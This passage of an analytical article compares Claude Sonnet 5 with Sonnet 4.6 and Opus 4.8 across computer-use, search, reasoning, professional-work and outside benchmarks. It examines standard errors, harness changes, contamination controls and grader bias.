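On version 4.0, Opus 4.8 solved nearly twice as many tasks as Sonnet 5, a lead of 11.2 points. The error margins around the two scores don't overlap, but they cover only random variation between runs, not the choice of tasks. With 66 tasks, the usual formula gives a standard error of 6.6 points for the difference, so the lead is strong evidence about these tasks but weaker evidence about hard terminal work in general.

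Some of Sonnet 5's failures may also come from the setup. The developers noticed that it sometimes ran out of time even with eight hours per task, and often struggled to stay within its output limit. They hadn't turned on a setting that allows up to 128,000 tokens of output, which might have helped. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens over the whole run, compared with 6.4 billion for Opus 4.8.

But a model can use many tokens and still score well. Sonnet 5.5, the successor to Sonnet 5, used 19.4 billion tokens on the same tasks and solved 61.8% of them, five times as many as Sonnet 5 solved.

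The tasks therefore seem to account for much of the near-tie on version 2.1. When two models each solve about four tasks in five, they must solve many of the same tasks, and those add nothing to the gap between their scores. The near-tie is reasonable evidence that Sonnet 5 can replace Opus 4.8 on terminal work of that difficulty. For harder work, the results in Claude Code suggest that Opus 4.8 is the safer choice.

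## Anthropic's tests of computer use and web search

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that Sonnet 5 can use "tools like browsers and terminals". Two of Anthropic's tests relate to browser use. In OSWorld-Verified, an agent operates a desktop computer by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. In BrowseComp, an agent looks for obscure facts online using text-based search tools instead of a browser window. Sonnet 5 did slightly better than Sonnet 4.6 on OSWorld-Verified and much better on BrowseComp, where it tied with Opus 4.8.

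| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 78.5% | 81.2% | 83.4% | 55% |
| BrowseComp (one agent) | 76.2% | 84.7% | 84.3% | 105% |

### How an OSWorld task works

The original benchmark, *OSWorld* (2024), has 369 tasks, with scripts that set up the computer and check the result. Most testers leave out the eight tasks that involve Google Drive because Google accounts are awkward to automate. Anthropic ran the other 361.

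Each task starts on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that runs Ubuntu, a version of Linux. In an example from Epoch AI, the machine has a presentation open and the instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." The harness sends the agent this instruction and a screenshot. The agent replies with an action, such as clicking a particular point or typing. The harness carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot, and the process repeats. In Anthropic's runs, the screen resolution is 1080p and the agent can take at most 100 steps.

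When the agent stops, a script checks the final state of the machine, in this case the slides, but not the steps the agent took. About 8% of the tasks are impossible by design, usually because the program lacks the requested feature, and the agent passes these by saying they can't be done.

According to Epoch AI, the median task needs six actions and only 12% need more than 20. One of the longest tasks, marking a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the scores in a spreadsheet, needs 104 actions. An agent that performed them one at a time would run out of steps.

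"Verified" refers to a repair of the benchmark in July 2025. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) says about ten people spent two months fixing more than 300 reported problems. Some websites had started blocking automated visitors. Other tasks failed before the agent had done anything. One setup script pressed the down key eight times to reach the ninth line of a document, which only worked if the word processor had finished loading.

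### A gain of about ten tasks

Anthropic ran all three models at max effort and averaged five runs. The share of the gap closed is

(81.2 − 78.5) / (83.4 − 78.5) = 2.7 / 4.9 ≈ 55%

Sonnet 5 is probably better than Sonnet 4.6 at these tasks, but the test doesn't settle it. Sonnet 5 scored 2.7 points higher, a gain of about ten of the 361 tasks. With that many tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 3.0, which is larger than the gain. But this calculation ignores the repeated runs and the fact that both models did the same tasks. If all the error came from random variation between runs, averaging five runs would reduce the error in the difference to 1.3 points, about half the gain.

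The 55% figure is even less certain. On the pessimistic calculation, it could be off by about 50 percentage points in either direction, so Sonnet 5 may have closed almost none of the gap or all of it. Anthropic doesn't report the task-by-task results that would narrow this range.

In percentage points, this is one of the smallest gains in Anthropic's summary table. Only a test of legal work shows smaller ones. A likely reason is that there wasn't much left to gain. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the tasks have serious errors, which is roughly 36 tasks, twice the 18 that separate Sonnet 4.6 from Opus 4.8. (XLANG Lab may have fixed some of them since that review.)

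As with SWE-bench, some errors make a task too hard and others make it too easy. In one task, the agent must look for rental cars in Boston from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the script also requires pick-up and drop-off times of noon, which the instructions don't mention. In another, the agent must zoom out "a little bit" from an oversized spreadsheet, but the script accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.

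The top leaderboard scores also suggest a ceiling of around 90%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official rankings from August, lists Anthropic's larger Fable 5 at 86.0% and the leading system at 90.2%. If the ceiling is about 90%, Sonnet 4.6 had only about 11.5 points left to gain, and Sonnet 5 gained nearly a quarter of them.

### What an OSWorld score measures

Some of the difference between two models' OSWorld scores could come from scripting rather than skill with a mouse. Epoch AI found that an agent can complete about 15% of the tasks with a terminal alone, and can replace much of the clicking in another 30% with typed commands and Python scripts. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, installed Python libraries when it had to collect contact details from several documents into a table. OSWorld therefore partly tests the same skills as Terminal-Bench.

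Some of it could also come from guessing what an instruction means. In one task, the agent has to align "the first textbox" on three slides, but the instruction doesn't specify whether to move the box or the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this was clear enough to be fair. Guessing what an instruction means is useful because people give vague instructions too, but it's a different skill from operating a computer.

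All three models beat the human score of 72% from the original study, but this doesn't show that they are better than a competent office worker. The human testers were college students who probably didn't know some of the programs, and they worked on the version of the test that XLANG Lab later had to repair. Anthropic wrote in February that Sonnet 4.6 still lagged behind the most skilled humans at using computers.

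### A corrected score for Sonnet 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Sonnet 4.6 reports a score of 72.5% on OSWorld-Verified. By June, the figure for the same model at the same effort level was 78.5%.

Anthropic had changed its harness in two ways, which it first described in the Opus 4.8 system card. It fixed a bug in the zoom tool, which enlarges part of the screen. The bug appeared when the agent combined zooming with several actions in one batch. Anthropic also raised the token limit for each turn from 16,000 to 128,000. Under the old limit, an agent that reasoned at length could run out of tokens before it chose an action. When Anthropic reran Sonnet 4.6 with both changes, it found that its earlier results had understated the model's performance.

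Against the February score, Sonnet 5's gain would look more than three times as large:

81.2 − 72.5 = 8.7 points, compared with 81.2 − 78.5 = 2.7 points

The share of the gap closed would rise from 55% to 80%. Six of the 8.7 points would come from the software and settings around the model, not from Sonnet 5 itself. Memory limits, which are also part of that setup, had an equally large effect on Terminal-Bench.

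Anthropic used the corrected score in its comparison, although the old one would have made Sonnet 5 look better. Comparing the scores from each model's own system card gives the wrong result, and the February document contains no warning about this.

Anthropic attributes the whole six-point change to its harness, but XLANG Lab also keeps editing the tasks. Epoch AI found that about 10% of the instructions had changed since the Verified release. If Anthropic used a newer copy of the tasks in June, these edits could account for some of the change. They wouldn't affect the comparison between the three models as long as all three ran on the same copy.

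### How BrowseComp works

BrowseComp, from OpenAI, has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. A made-up example is "Which novel by a former lighthouse keeper won a regional prize in a year when one of the judges was a marine biologist?" No single search is likely to answer this, so the agent has to find lists of prizes, look up the judges and check the authors' biographies, and it will follow many false leads.

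The agent works in the usual loop with two tools, one that searches the web and one that fetches a page. It can also write code that uses these tools, which Anthropic calls programmatic tool calling. For the lighthouse question, it could write a short program that runs 20 searches and keeps only the passages that mention a judge. This saves tokens because the rest of the text never enters the conversation.

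A long search still produces more text than the model can read at once. When the conversation reaches 200,000 tokens, the harness summarises the older parts and the agent continues from the summary, a process called context compaction. The agent can use up to 10 million tokens in total, ten times Sonnet 5's context window.

The token budget has a large effect on the score. In February, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.7% with 1 million tokens, 69.7% with 3 million and 74.7% with 10 million. That 10-point rise is larger than Sonnet 5's gain over Sonnet 4.6.

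The live web also contains some of the answers. To limit contamination, Anthropic blocks a list of web addresses and any page that contains the word "browsecomp". The list includes OpenAI's code repository, the paper that introduced the test, a ZDNET news article and all of Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models.

This filter would miss pages on other sites that repeated a question without naming the test. In March, Anthropic found nine more cases in which Sonnet 4.6 had reached an answer in an unintended way, and lowered the model's score from 74.7% to 74.0%. For Sonnet 5's BrowseComp run, Anthropic mentions only the blocklist, not the transcript check it used for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

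### A tie with Opus 4.8

On BrowseComp, Sonnet 5 closed slightly more than the whole gap:

(84.7 − 76.2) / (84.3 − 76.2) = 8.5 / 8.1 ≈ 105%

With 1,266 questions, the standard error is about 1.6 points for the difference between Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6, and about 1.4 points for the difference between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's gain of 8.5 points over Sonnet 4.6 is more than five times its standard error, so chance can't plausibly explain it.

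Sonnet 5 leads Opus 4.8 by only 0.4 points, or about five questions, which is fewer than the nine Anthropic struck from Sonnet 4.6's score in March. Two standard errors either side of that lead gives a range from a 2.5-point lead for Opus 4.8 to a 3.3-point lead for Sonnet 5, so the result doesn't show that Sonnet 5 is the better searcher. This tie is still much better supported than the one on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks.

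Sonnet 4.6's score changed on this test too, from 74.0% after the March correction to 76.2% in June. In between, Anthropic improved its blocklist, started compacting at 200,000 tokens and switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason at each point. The new setup may not suit Sonnet 4.6 perfectly, because in February Anthropic had turned thinking off for this test after finding that the model scored better without it. Sonnet 5's true advantage could therefore be smaller than 8.5 points, though probably not by much.

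Anthropic also reports scores for several agents working together. Opus 4.8 got its best result, 88.5%, when a coordinating agent split the question among other agents, which did all the searching. Sonnet 5 scored 86.6% with several agents, but Anthropic doesn't describe how they were arranged.

With several agents each, Opus 4.8 leads Sonnet 5 by 1.9 points. Sonnet 5's 86.6% is a multi-agent score, so it isn't directly comparable with Opus 4.8's single-agent score of 84.3%. The 1.9-point lead is only about one and a half standard errors, and the two multi-agent setups may have differed, so it is weak evidence that Opus 4.8 benefits more from using several agents.

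### The corrected chart

Anthropic's announcement included a chart of BrowseComp scores against cost at different effort levels. The first version showed Sonnet 5 trailing Opus 4.8. Anthropic replaced it on release day, explaining in a note that the data came from "a simpler methodology" than its standard one and underestimated Sonnet 5's performance. The new chart used the system card's setup, with its 10-million-token budget, compaction and programmatic tool calling. Anthropic also rewrote the surrounding text.

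The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026) added the new chart the next day. It reported that Sonnet 5 was now roughly level with Opus 4.8 and further ahead of Sonnet 4.6 than before, but asked whether the model was a better deal if it used more tokens to get there. (Anthropic's own system card describes the two models as comparable in accuracy "for a given task cost".)

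Schmalbach criticized the correction in *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad*, complaining that the public had to compare screenshots to see what had changed. He noted that the cost axis ended at about $10 on the old chart and $50 on the new one. He wanted Anthropic to publish both charts with their data and list every change.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, published a month earlier, already describes the same token budget, compaction and tools, so the suspicion that Anthropic chose a new method to improve a disappointing result doesn't fit the dates. The score of 84.7% also comes from the Sonnet 5 system card, not the replacement chart.

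Schmalbach's complaint about transparency is fair. The first chart had some value because it showed how the models compared in a simpler setup than Anthropic's, which is what many developers will run. If Sonnet 5 trails Opus 4.8 without the large budget and the extra tools, those developers would want to know by how much. Anthropic didn't include the old scores in its note or explain which parts of the method made the difference.

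### Searching the web and operating a browser

BrowseComp is good evidence that Sonnet 5 can replace Opus 4.8 for finding facts online, at least with a generous budget. It is much weaker evidence about how well Sonnet 5 operates websites, because the agent receives page contents through its tools and never has to find a button, fill in a booking form or deal with a menu that covers half the screen.

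OSWorld-Verified tests these skills, but it covers spreadsheets, image editors and other programs as well as the browser. Only about 10% of the tasks depend on live data from the internet. Anthropic reports one score for the whole test, so readers can't tell whether any of Sonnet 5's ten extra tasks involved a browser.

In WebArena, an agent carries out tasks on working copies of websites such as shops and forums. Anthropic ran Sonnet 4.6 on this test, but its system card for Sonnet 5 doesn't include it. The card also leaves out OSWorld 2.0, a separate benchmark with 108 tasks across desktop and web applications. Epoch AI reports that those tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, whereas most tasks in the original OSWorld take a person a few minutes.

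## Anthropic's tests of reasoning, tool use and professional tasks

Anthropic also tested the models on expert questions, mathematical proofs, office software, and financial and legal work. Sonnet 5 scored higher than Sonnet 4.6 on every test in the table below, though only slightly higher on the legal one. It roughly tied with Opus 4.8 on financial work, and on expert questions when it could search the web. On the other tests, it scored about halfway between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

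| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 34.6% | 43.2% | 49.8% | 57% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 46.8% | 57.4% | 57.9% | 95% |
| USAMO 2026 | 55.0% | 79.5% | 96.7% | 59% |
| Toolathlon (Pass@1) | 49.4% | 54.3% | 59.9% | 47% |
| OfficeQA | 68.7% | 73.3% | 77.6% | 52% |
| OfficeQA Pro | 53.4% | 59.4% | 66.2% | 47% |
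| Real-World Finance v2 (rating) | 1000 | 1219 | 1222 | 99% |
| Legal Agent Benchmark, public tasks | 8.00% | 8.92% | 9.62% | 57% |

### Expert questions with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge, some with images. Anthropic ran it in two ways. In the first, the model can only reason from the question and what it learned in training. In the second, it can also search the web, open pages and run code.

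Without tools, the share of the gap closed is

(43.2 − 34.6) / (49.8 − 34.6) = 8.6 / 15.2 ≈ 57%

and with tools it is

(57.4 − 46.8) / (57.9 − 46.8) = 10.6 / 11.1 ≈ 95%

The standard error of the difference between two models is about 1.4 points. Without tools, Sonnet 5 scores 6.6 points below Opus 4.8, a gap far too large to be explained by chance. With tools, it scores 0.5 points lower, a difference of about a dozen questions that could easily be due to chance.

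Tools added 14.2 points to Sonnet 5's score but only 8.1 to Opus 4.8's, probably because a smaller model stores fewer facts and so gains more from looking them up. In *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes factual knowledge as a strength of big models. He notes that Sonnet 5 answered fewer questions on another test of factual knowledge because it correctly identified the ones it couldn't answer.

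Two chart-reading tests, ChartMuseum and CharXiv Reasoning, fit this explanation. Their tools are Python and a way to crop images, which help a model examine a chart but don't supply missing knowledge. Anthropic found that these tools raised every model's score. But the share of the gap that Sonnet 5 closed barely changed, from 65% to 66% on ChartMuseum and from 61% to 65% on CharXiv.

Leaked answers found through web search are an unlikely cause of the near-tie because both models had the same opportunity to find them, though a model that searches more would benefit more. Anthropic used a blocklist, as it did for BrowseComp, and had Opus 4.6 check the transcripts for copied answers. The blocklists for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are identical. Neither includes a mirror of Hugging Face, the dataset site, which is on the longer list that Anthropic published with Fable 5 three weeks before Sonnet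 5 came out. The transcript check was therefore the only safeguard against answers taken from any copies of the test on that mirror.

The improvement over Sonnet 4.6 is better supported, because Artificial Analysis (2026) also measured a gain of 10 points on this exam. It still found Opus 4.8 ahead on tests that rely heavily on reasoning and knowledge.

### Olympiad proofs

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is a two-day competition in which high school students write full proofs for six problems. The 2026 competition took place on 21 and 22 March, after Anthropic had collected almost all of Sonnet 5's pretraining data, so contamination is unlikely.

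Each model attempted every problem ten times at high effort. Anthropic didn't use max effort because higher settings sometimes exceeded the 300,000-token limit. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each proof, which makes it harder for judges to recognise a model by its style. Three models then graded each proof, and the lowest grade counted.

Sonnet 5 scored 79.5%, which is 24.5 points higher than Sonnet 4.6 and closes 59% of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. It also beat Opus 4.7, which Anthropic scored at 69.3%. But it was still well behind Opus 4.8, which scored 96.7%, and lost about six times as many marks.

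Six problems are very few, however, even with ten attempts at each. Each problem is worth 16.7% of the total, so the 17.2-point gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 equals about one problem.

The difference looks smaller on ArXivMath, a set of 81 problems that come from recent research papers and require only a final answer. Sonnet 5 scored 65.7% without tools and 72.2% with them, and Mowshowitz lists Opus 4.8 at 71%. This may be partly because finding the right answer is easier than proving it.

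### How a Toolathlon task works

Toolathlon tests whether an agent can complete a job that involves several applications. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes its 108 tasks, which use 32 applications, such as Google Calendar, the workspace app Notion and the database service BigQuery. The applications offer 604 tools in total, each of which performs one kind of action, such as sending an email or adding a calendar event.

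In one task, the agent has to grade a programming assignment. It searches an inbox for the students' submissions, downloads the attached Python files and runs each one. Some students have submitted more than once, and only their latest version counts. Each file earns 10 points if it works and none if it has an error. The agent then enters the grades in Canvas, a website for managing courses.

As in OSWorld, a script checks the final state of the applications, and the agent either passes or fails.

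The instructions are often vague, as a real user's might be. In another task, the agent has to update a table of job candidates from a folder of résumés. The instructions leave out how to format the entries and where to find which jobs are still open, so the agent has to look at the existing rows and search the workspace. The agent also gets an average of about 70 tools per task, many of which it doesn't need.

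Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model of October 2025, solved 38.6% of the tasks. The same model scored 41.0% in Anthropic's own harness, which uses frozen copies of financial data and software. Anthropic estimates that this setup adds about 3 points to every Claude model's score.

### Average success and reliability

Each model attempted every task three times, so Pass@3 counts the tasks it solved at least once and Pass³ those it solved every time.

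| Measure | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 49.4% | 54.3% | 59.9% | 47% |
| Pass@3 | 60.2% | 63.0% | 67.6% | 38% |
| Pass³ | 38.0% | 40.7% | 48.1% | 27% |

Sonnet 5 solved 63.0% of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 40.7% all three times. If it had the same 54.3% chance on every task, those figures would be 90% and 16%. It can therefore do some tasks dependably and others hardly ever, with a smaller group in between.

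The three percentages also determine how many tasks each model solved never, once, twice or every time. For Sonnet 5, they correspond to 176 successes in 324 attempts, 68 tasks solved at least once and 44 solved every time. Those 44 tasks account for 132 successes. The other 44 successes came from 24 tasks, which is only possible if Sonnet 5 solved 20 of them twice and 4 of them once. The same arithmetic works for the other two models:

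| Successes in three attempts | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 tasks | 40 tasks | 35 tasks |
| 1 | 11 tasks | 4 tasks | 4 tasks |
| 2 | 13 tasks | 20 tasks | 17 tasks |
| 3 | 41 tasks | 44 tasks | 52 tasks |

The two Sonnets differ mostly in the middle rows. Compared with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 has seven fewer tasks that it solved once and seven more that it solved twice, but only three more that it solved every time. Its reliability therefore improved less than its average success. For someone who wants to hand over a job without checking the result, Sonnet 5 is slightly better than Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.8 is still clearly better than both.

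These gains were measured on a small number of tasks. The 4.9-point gain in Pass@1 has a standard error between 3.9 and 6.8 points, depending on how much of the error comes from luck within a run. The three-task gain in Pass³ could easily be chance.

Anthropic says about a quarter of the tasks are also impossible to satisfy as published, but it left them in. The highest possible score is therefore around 75%, and about 27 of the 40 tasks Sonnet 5 never solved were probably impossible for any model. As with SWE-bench Pro, tasks that every model fails don't affect the share of the gap closed.

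Li and colleagues suspected that many failures happen because agents stop before looking at all the available information. Sonnet 5 averaged 26.0 turns per task, compared with 16.5 for Sonnet 4.6, so greater persistence may explain some of its gain. But persistence isn't the only way to do well, since Anthropic found that the older Opus 4.6 beat Sonnet 5 on all three measures with an average of 16.9 turns.

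### Questions about Treasury documents

OfficeQA, from the data company Databricks, tests whether an agent can find the right tables in decades of US Treasury bulletins and calculate a figure from them. The agent's answer must match the correct one exactly. OfficeQA Pro is a subset of 133 harder questions.

Sonnet 5 closed 52% of the gap on the full test and 47% on Pro. The comparison is slightly uneven because Anthropic averaged five runs for Sonnet 5 but ran Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 only once.

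Both Sonnet models also reached the output limit while still reasoning in roughly 9–15% of attempts, and Anthropic counted these unanswered attempts as wrong. Anthropic gives no such figure for Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 trails Opus 4.8 by only 4.3 points on the full test, so if Opus 4.8 hit the limit less often, some or all of that gap could come from reasoning that ran past the limit rather than from wrong answers, though a customer with the same limit would still get no answer in those cases.

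Anthropic supplied the bulletins as extracted text and says all models score substantially lower when they read the original PDFs.

### Financial work judged in pairs

Real-World Finance v2 is Anthropic's own test of 294 tasks that resemble the daily work of finance professionals, such as building a financial model, checking someone else's, or valuing a company. The tasks have no single correct answer, so two AI models do the same task and Opus 4.8 picks the better result. Anthropic turns these choices into Elo ratings.

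Sonnet 5's rating of 1219 is effectively equal to Opus 4.8's 1222. It is 219 points above Sonnet 4.6's, and the Elo formula predicts how often Sonnet 5 should win:

1 / (1 + 10^(−219/400)) ≈ 78%

But Sonnet 5 won 69% of its comparisons with Sonnet 4.6. If the grader compared the two once per task, the standard error of that figure is 2.7 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the nine-point difference.

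The way Anthropic fitted the ratings can explain it. To keep new results comparable with old ones, Anthropic held four models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos and Fable 5) at their previously published ratings, called anchors. It then gave Sonnet 5 the rating at which its predicted total wins across all opponents equaled its actual total. Predicted and actual wins can still differ against individual opponents.

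If Sonnet 5 had been compared only with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and had won 69% and 58.5% of those comparisons (the second figure is invented), the first result alone would give it a rating of 1139 and the second alone would give it 1282. The best fit to both is 1219, because the win rates the formula predicts at that rating, 77.9% and 49.6%, add up to the same total as the two results, 127.5. The prediction is still about nine percentage points too high against Sonnet 4.6 and nine too low against Opus 4.8. If those two models' ratings were not anchored, the fit could have moved them closer together to reduce the error.

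Something similar probably happened with the real data. Sonnet 5 did worse against Sonnet 4.6 than its rating predicts, so it must have done better than predicted against other models. Its results against Fable 5 account for little of this. Mowshowitz gives Fable 5's rating as 1374, which predicts a 71% win rate against Sonnet 5, and the actual rate was 69%. The rest must have come from Sonnet 5's comparisons with Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 or Mythos, but Anthropic doesn't report those win rates.

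The ratings therefore overstate how often Sonnet 5 beats Sonnet 4.6. A 69% win rate corresponds to a lead of 139 points, which would be 63% of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 instead of 99%. Sonnet 5 is still a clear improvement over Sonnet 4.6. Its tie with Opus 4.8 is plausible, but the win rate between those two models would be better evidence than ratings that also depend on results against several other opponents.

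### Legal work

The Legal Agent Benchmark comes from Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers. Each task gives the agent a short request, like one from a partner to a junior lawyer, and a set of emails, templates and case files. The agent has to produce a finished document, which Sonnet 4.6 grades against a list of typically 56 criteria written by experts. The agent passes only if the document meets every criterion.

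Anthropic ran 1,235 of the public tasks five times. The share of full passes rose from 8.00% for Sonnet 4.6 to 8.92% for Sonnet 5, a difference of about 11 tasks. The average share of criteria met fell slightly, from 88.48% to 88.26%. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports 9.62% full passes and an average of 89.01% of criteria met.

A model can fully pass more tasks without meeting more criteria if its mistakes fall in fewer documents. For example, if two documents have 50 criteria each, a model that misses two criteria in total meets 98% of them. It passes neither task if it misses one criterion in each document, but passes one task if both misses are in the same document. Sonnet 5 may have produced a few more perfect documents without making fewer mistakes overall.

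Harvey also tested the models on held-out tasks, where Sonnet 4.6 passed 5.4% and Sonnet 5 passed 5.8%. According to Vellum, Harvey described Opus 4.8 as the first model to pass more than 10% of tasks overall. If Harvey meant the held-out tasks, Sonnet 5 closed less than a tenth of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on those tasks, compared with 57% on the public tasks.

The legal results are the weakest evidence of progress in this group of tests. They also show that a high average score doesn't guarantee acceptable work, since even Opus 4.8 meets 89% of the criteria on average but produces a fully acceptable document less than one time in ten.

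### Grading by a related model

Toolathlon and OfficeQA use scripts or exact matching for grading. In the other four tests in the table, Claude models do some or all of the grading. A model might give higher scores to work that resembles its own, and Opus 4.8 graded its own work in the finance test, while Sonnet 4.6 graded its own in the legal test.

If a grader preferred Claude models in general, all three models would benefit, so the bias would matter less here than in a comparison with another company's models. The risk is that a grader favors one Claude model over another. If Opus 4.8 preferred its own financial work, Sonnet 5 would deserve a higher rating than it got. If Sonnet 4.6 was lenient with its own legal documents, Sonnet 5's real improvement would be larger than 0.92 points.

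The bias could also favor Sonnet 5. Anthropic says it trained Sonnet 5 partly on text generated by other models, which it doesn't name. If some of that text came from recent Opus models, Sonnet 5's work may resemble Opus 4.8's more closely than Sonnet 4.6's work does, and Opus 4.8 may judge it more favorably for that reason.

The olympiad grading is the best protected against lenient judging. Two of the three judges were Claude models, but the lowest grade counts, so a lenient Claude judge can't raise a proof above the grade Gemini gives it. *Section 6*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that Gemini agreed on 58 of 60 solutions. Agreement may be lower for Sonnet 5, because it is a weaker model than Mythos Preview and judges probably disagree more about flawed proofs.

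A change of grader can shift scores by more than the difference between two models. HealthBench Professional is a test built from 525 conversations written by doctors. In May, Anthropic used Sonnet 4.6 as the grader and reported 41.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 55.8% for Opus 4.8. In June, it used Opus 4.8 as the grader and reported 44.2% for Sonnet 4.6 and 57.8% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 4.6's score rose 2.5 points between the two reports, which is more than the 2-point difference between the reported scores for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.

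Sonnet 5's score in its own system card is 2 points higher than Opus 4.8's score in its own, but that lead may be due to a change of grader. Sonnet 4.6's score rose 2.5 points between the two reports, probably because of the new grader. If Opus 4.8's score rose as much, it would be 58.3%, slightly ahead of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 4.6 graded its own answers more strictly than Opus 4.8 graded them, which is weak evidence against self-preference. Vellum notes that Sonnet 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools was also revised, to 46.8%, after an update to the grader.

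Rankings seem more stable than scores. Anthropic cites a finding from DRACO, a test of research reports, that changing the judge can move scores by 10–25 points without changing the order of the systems. That is reassuring about the large differences between Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6, but less so about near-ties with Opus 4.8, where a judge's slight preference could change the order.

The grading method may also affect how close Sonnet 5 appears to Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 ties with Opus 4.8 in the finance test and in two outside tests that use paired judgments, GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, but trails on Toolathlon and OfficeQA, where a wrong figure or a missed step means failure. A judge comparing two long documents can easily overlook such an error. There are exceptions to this pattern, as Sonnet 5 also came fairly close on AutomationBench, where scripts do the grading. Still, the finance tie is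 stronger evidence that Sonnet 5's work looks as good as Opus 4.8's than that its figures are correct as often.

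## Tests run or scored by outside organisations

Sonnet 5 comes closer to Opus 4.8 in most outside tests than in Anthropic's own. It roughly tied with Opus 4.8 on two tests of office work and scored slightly higher on FrontierCode, a coding test, but Opus 4.8 kept a clear lead in outside runs of hard terminal tasks. Sonnet 5 also beat Sonnet 4.6 by a wide margin on most outside tests. On SWE-bench Verified, however, Vals AI measured no improvement over Sonnet 4.6, whereas Anthropic had measured a gain of 5.6 points on the same tasks.

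| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1 | 47 | 53 | 56 | 67% |
| CritPt | 3% | 17% | 20.9% | 78% |
| GDPval-AA v2 (rating) | 1395 | 1618 | 1615 | 101% |
| CursorBench | 49% | 61.2% | 63.8% | 82% |
| FrontierCode v1, Main | 15.1% | 38.8% | 34.3% | 123% |
| Vals Index | 60.1% | 68.6% | 70.4% | 83% |

### The testers and their ties to Anthropic

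An outside organisation can keep its tasks private from all developers and run their models in the same harness. Private tasks matter most for coding because, as Cursor warns, agents can look up the known fixes for bugs in public projects.

Several of the testers have ties to Anthropic, however. Artificial Analysis tested Sonnet 5 before its release in support of Anthropic, although Anthropic describes the firm's tests of office work as independent. Both can be true if Anthropic provided early access and Artificial Analysis did the testing. Early access doesn't seem to have made Artificial Analysis more lenient, since it reported on release day that Sonnet 5 was still behind the older Opus 4.7 on the firm's index and cost more per task than Opus 4.8 at standard prices.

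Cursor and Cognition sell coding products that run on models like these. Cognition's *Claude Sonnet 5 is now available in Devin* (2026) both reported the FrontierCode result and offered the model to customers of Devin, the company's coding agent. Ten days later, Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) featured Silas Alberti, one of FrontierCode's creators, explaining how Cognition uses Fable 5. These ties are a reason to check Cognition's result against other evidence, though customers would soon complain if a company steered them towards a worse model.

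Anthropic also chose which outside results to include in its system card. Vals AI and Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with work by human experts, published their own results, which didn't go through this selection.

### An average of several tests

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several tests into one number. In June, when the index was at version 4.1, Sonnet 5 scored 53 at max effort, six points more than Sonnet 4.6. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) puts Opus 4.8 at 56. The share of the gap closed is

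(53 − 47) / (56 − 47) = 6 / 9 ≈ 67%

These are whole numbers, so rounding alone makes any share from 56% to 78% possible.

The improvement was uneven. In addition to the gains on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench 2.1, Artificial Analysis found gains of 14 points on CritPt and 7 on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Sonnet 5 also did much better on the firm's tests of office work. Scores on its other tests were relatively flat, so customers whose work resembles those tests may notice little difference.

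CritPt has 70 research-level physics problems, each like a small project for a new researcher. Active physicists wrote them, and a program checks the answers. Sonnet 5 scored 17%, equivalent to about 12 problems, compared with two for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic cites another Artificial Analysis result, 20.9% for Opus 4.8, which is equivalent to about 15 problems.

The gain over Sonnet 4.6 is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real. Sonnet 5 trails Opus 4.8 by 3.9 points, which is well within the standard error of 6.6 points. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam without tools are much better evidence that Opus 4.8 is still ahead on heavy reasoning.

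Scores from later versions of the index aren't comparable with these. In version 4.2, released in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a set of science questions that strong models had mastered, added two tests and gave private tests more weight. One of the added tests, AA-Briefcase, should by itself favour Sonnet 5, which had outscored Opus 4.8 on it. The index has since reached version 5.0.2 (Artificial Analysis, *All evaluations*).

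### Office work judged in pairs

GDPval-AA v2 tests whether an agent can produce the kind of work that professionals are paid for. Its 220 tasks come from a collection by OpenAI and cover 44 occupations in nine industries. The agent must deliver a finished product, such as a report, slides or a spreadsheet. Artificial Analysis runs every model in Stirrup, its open-source harness, which lets the agent run commands and browse the web.

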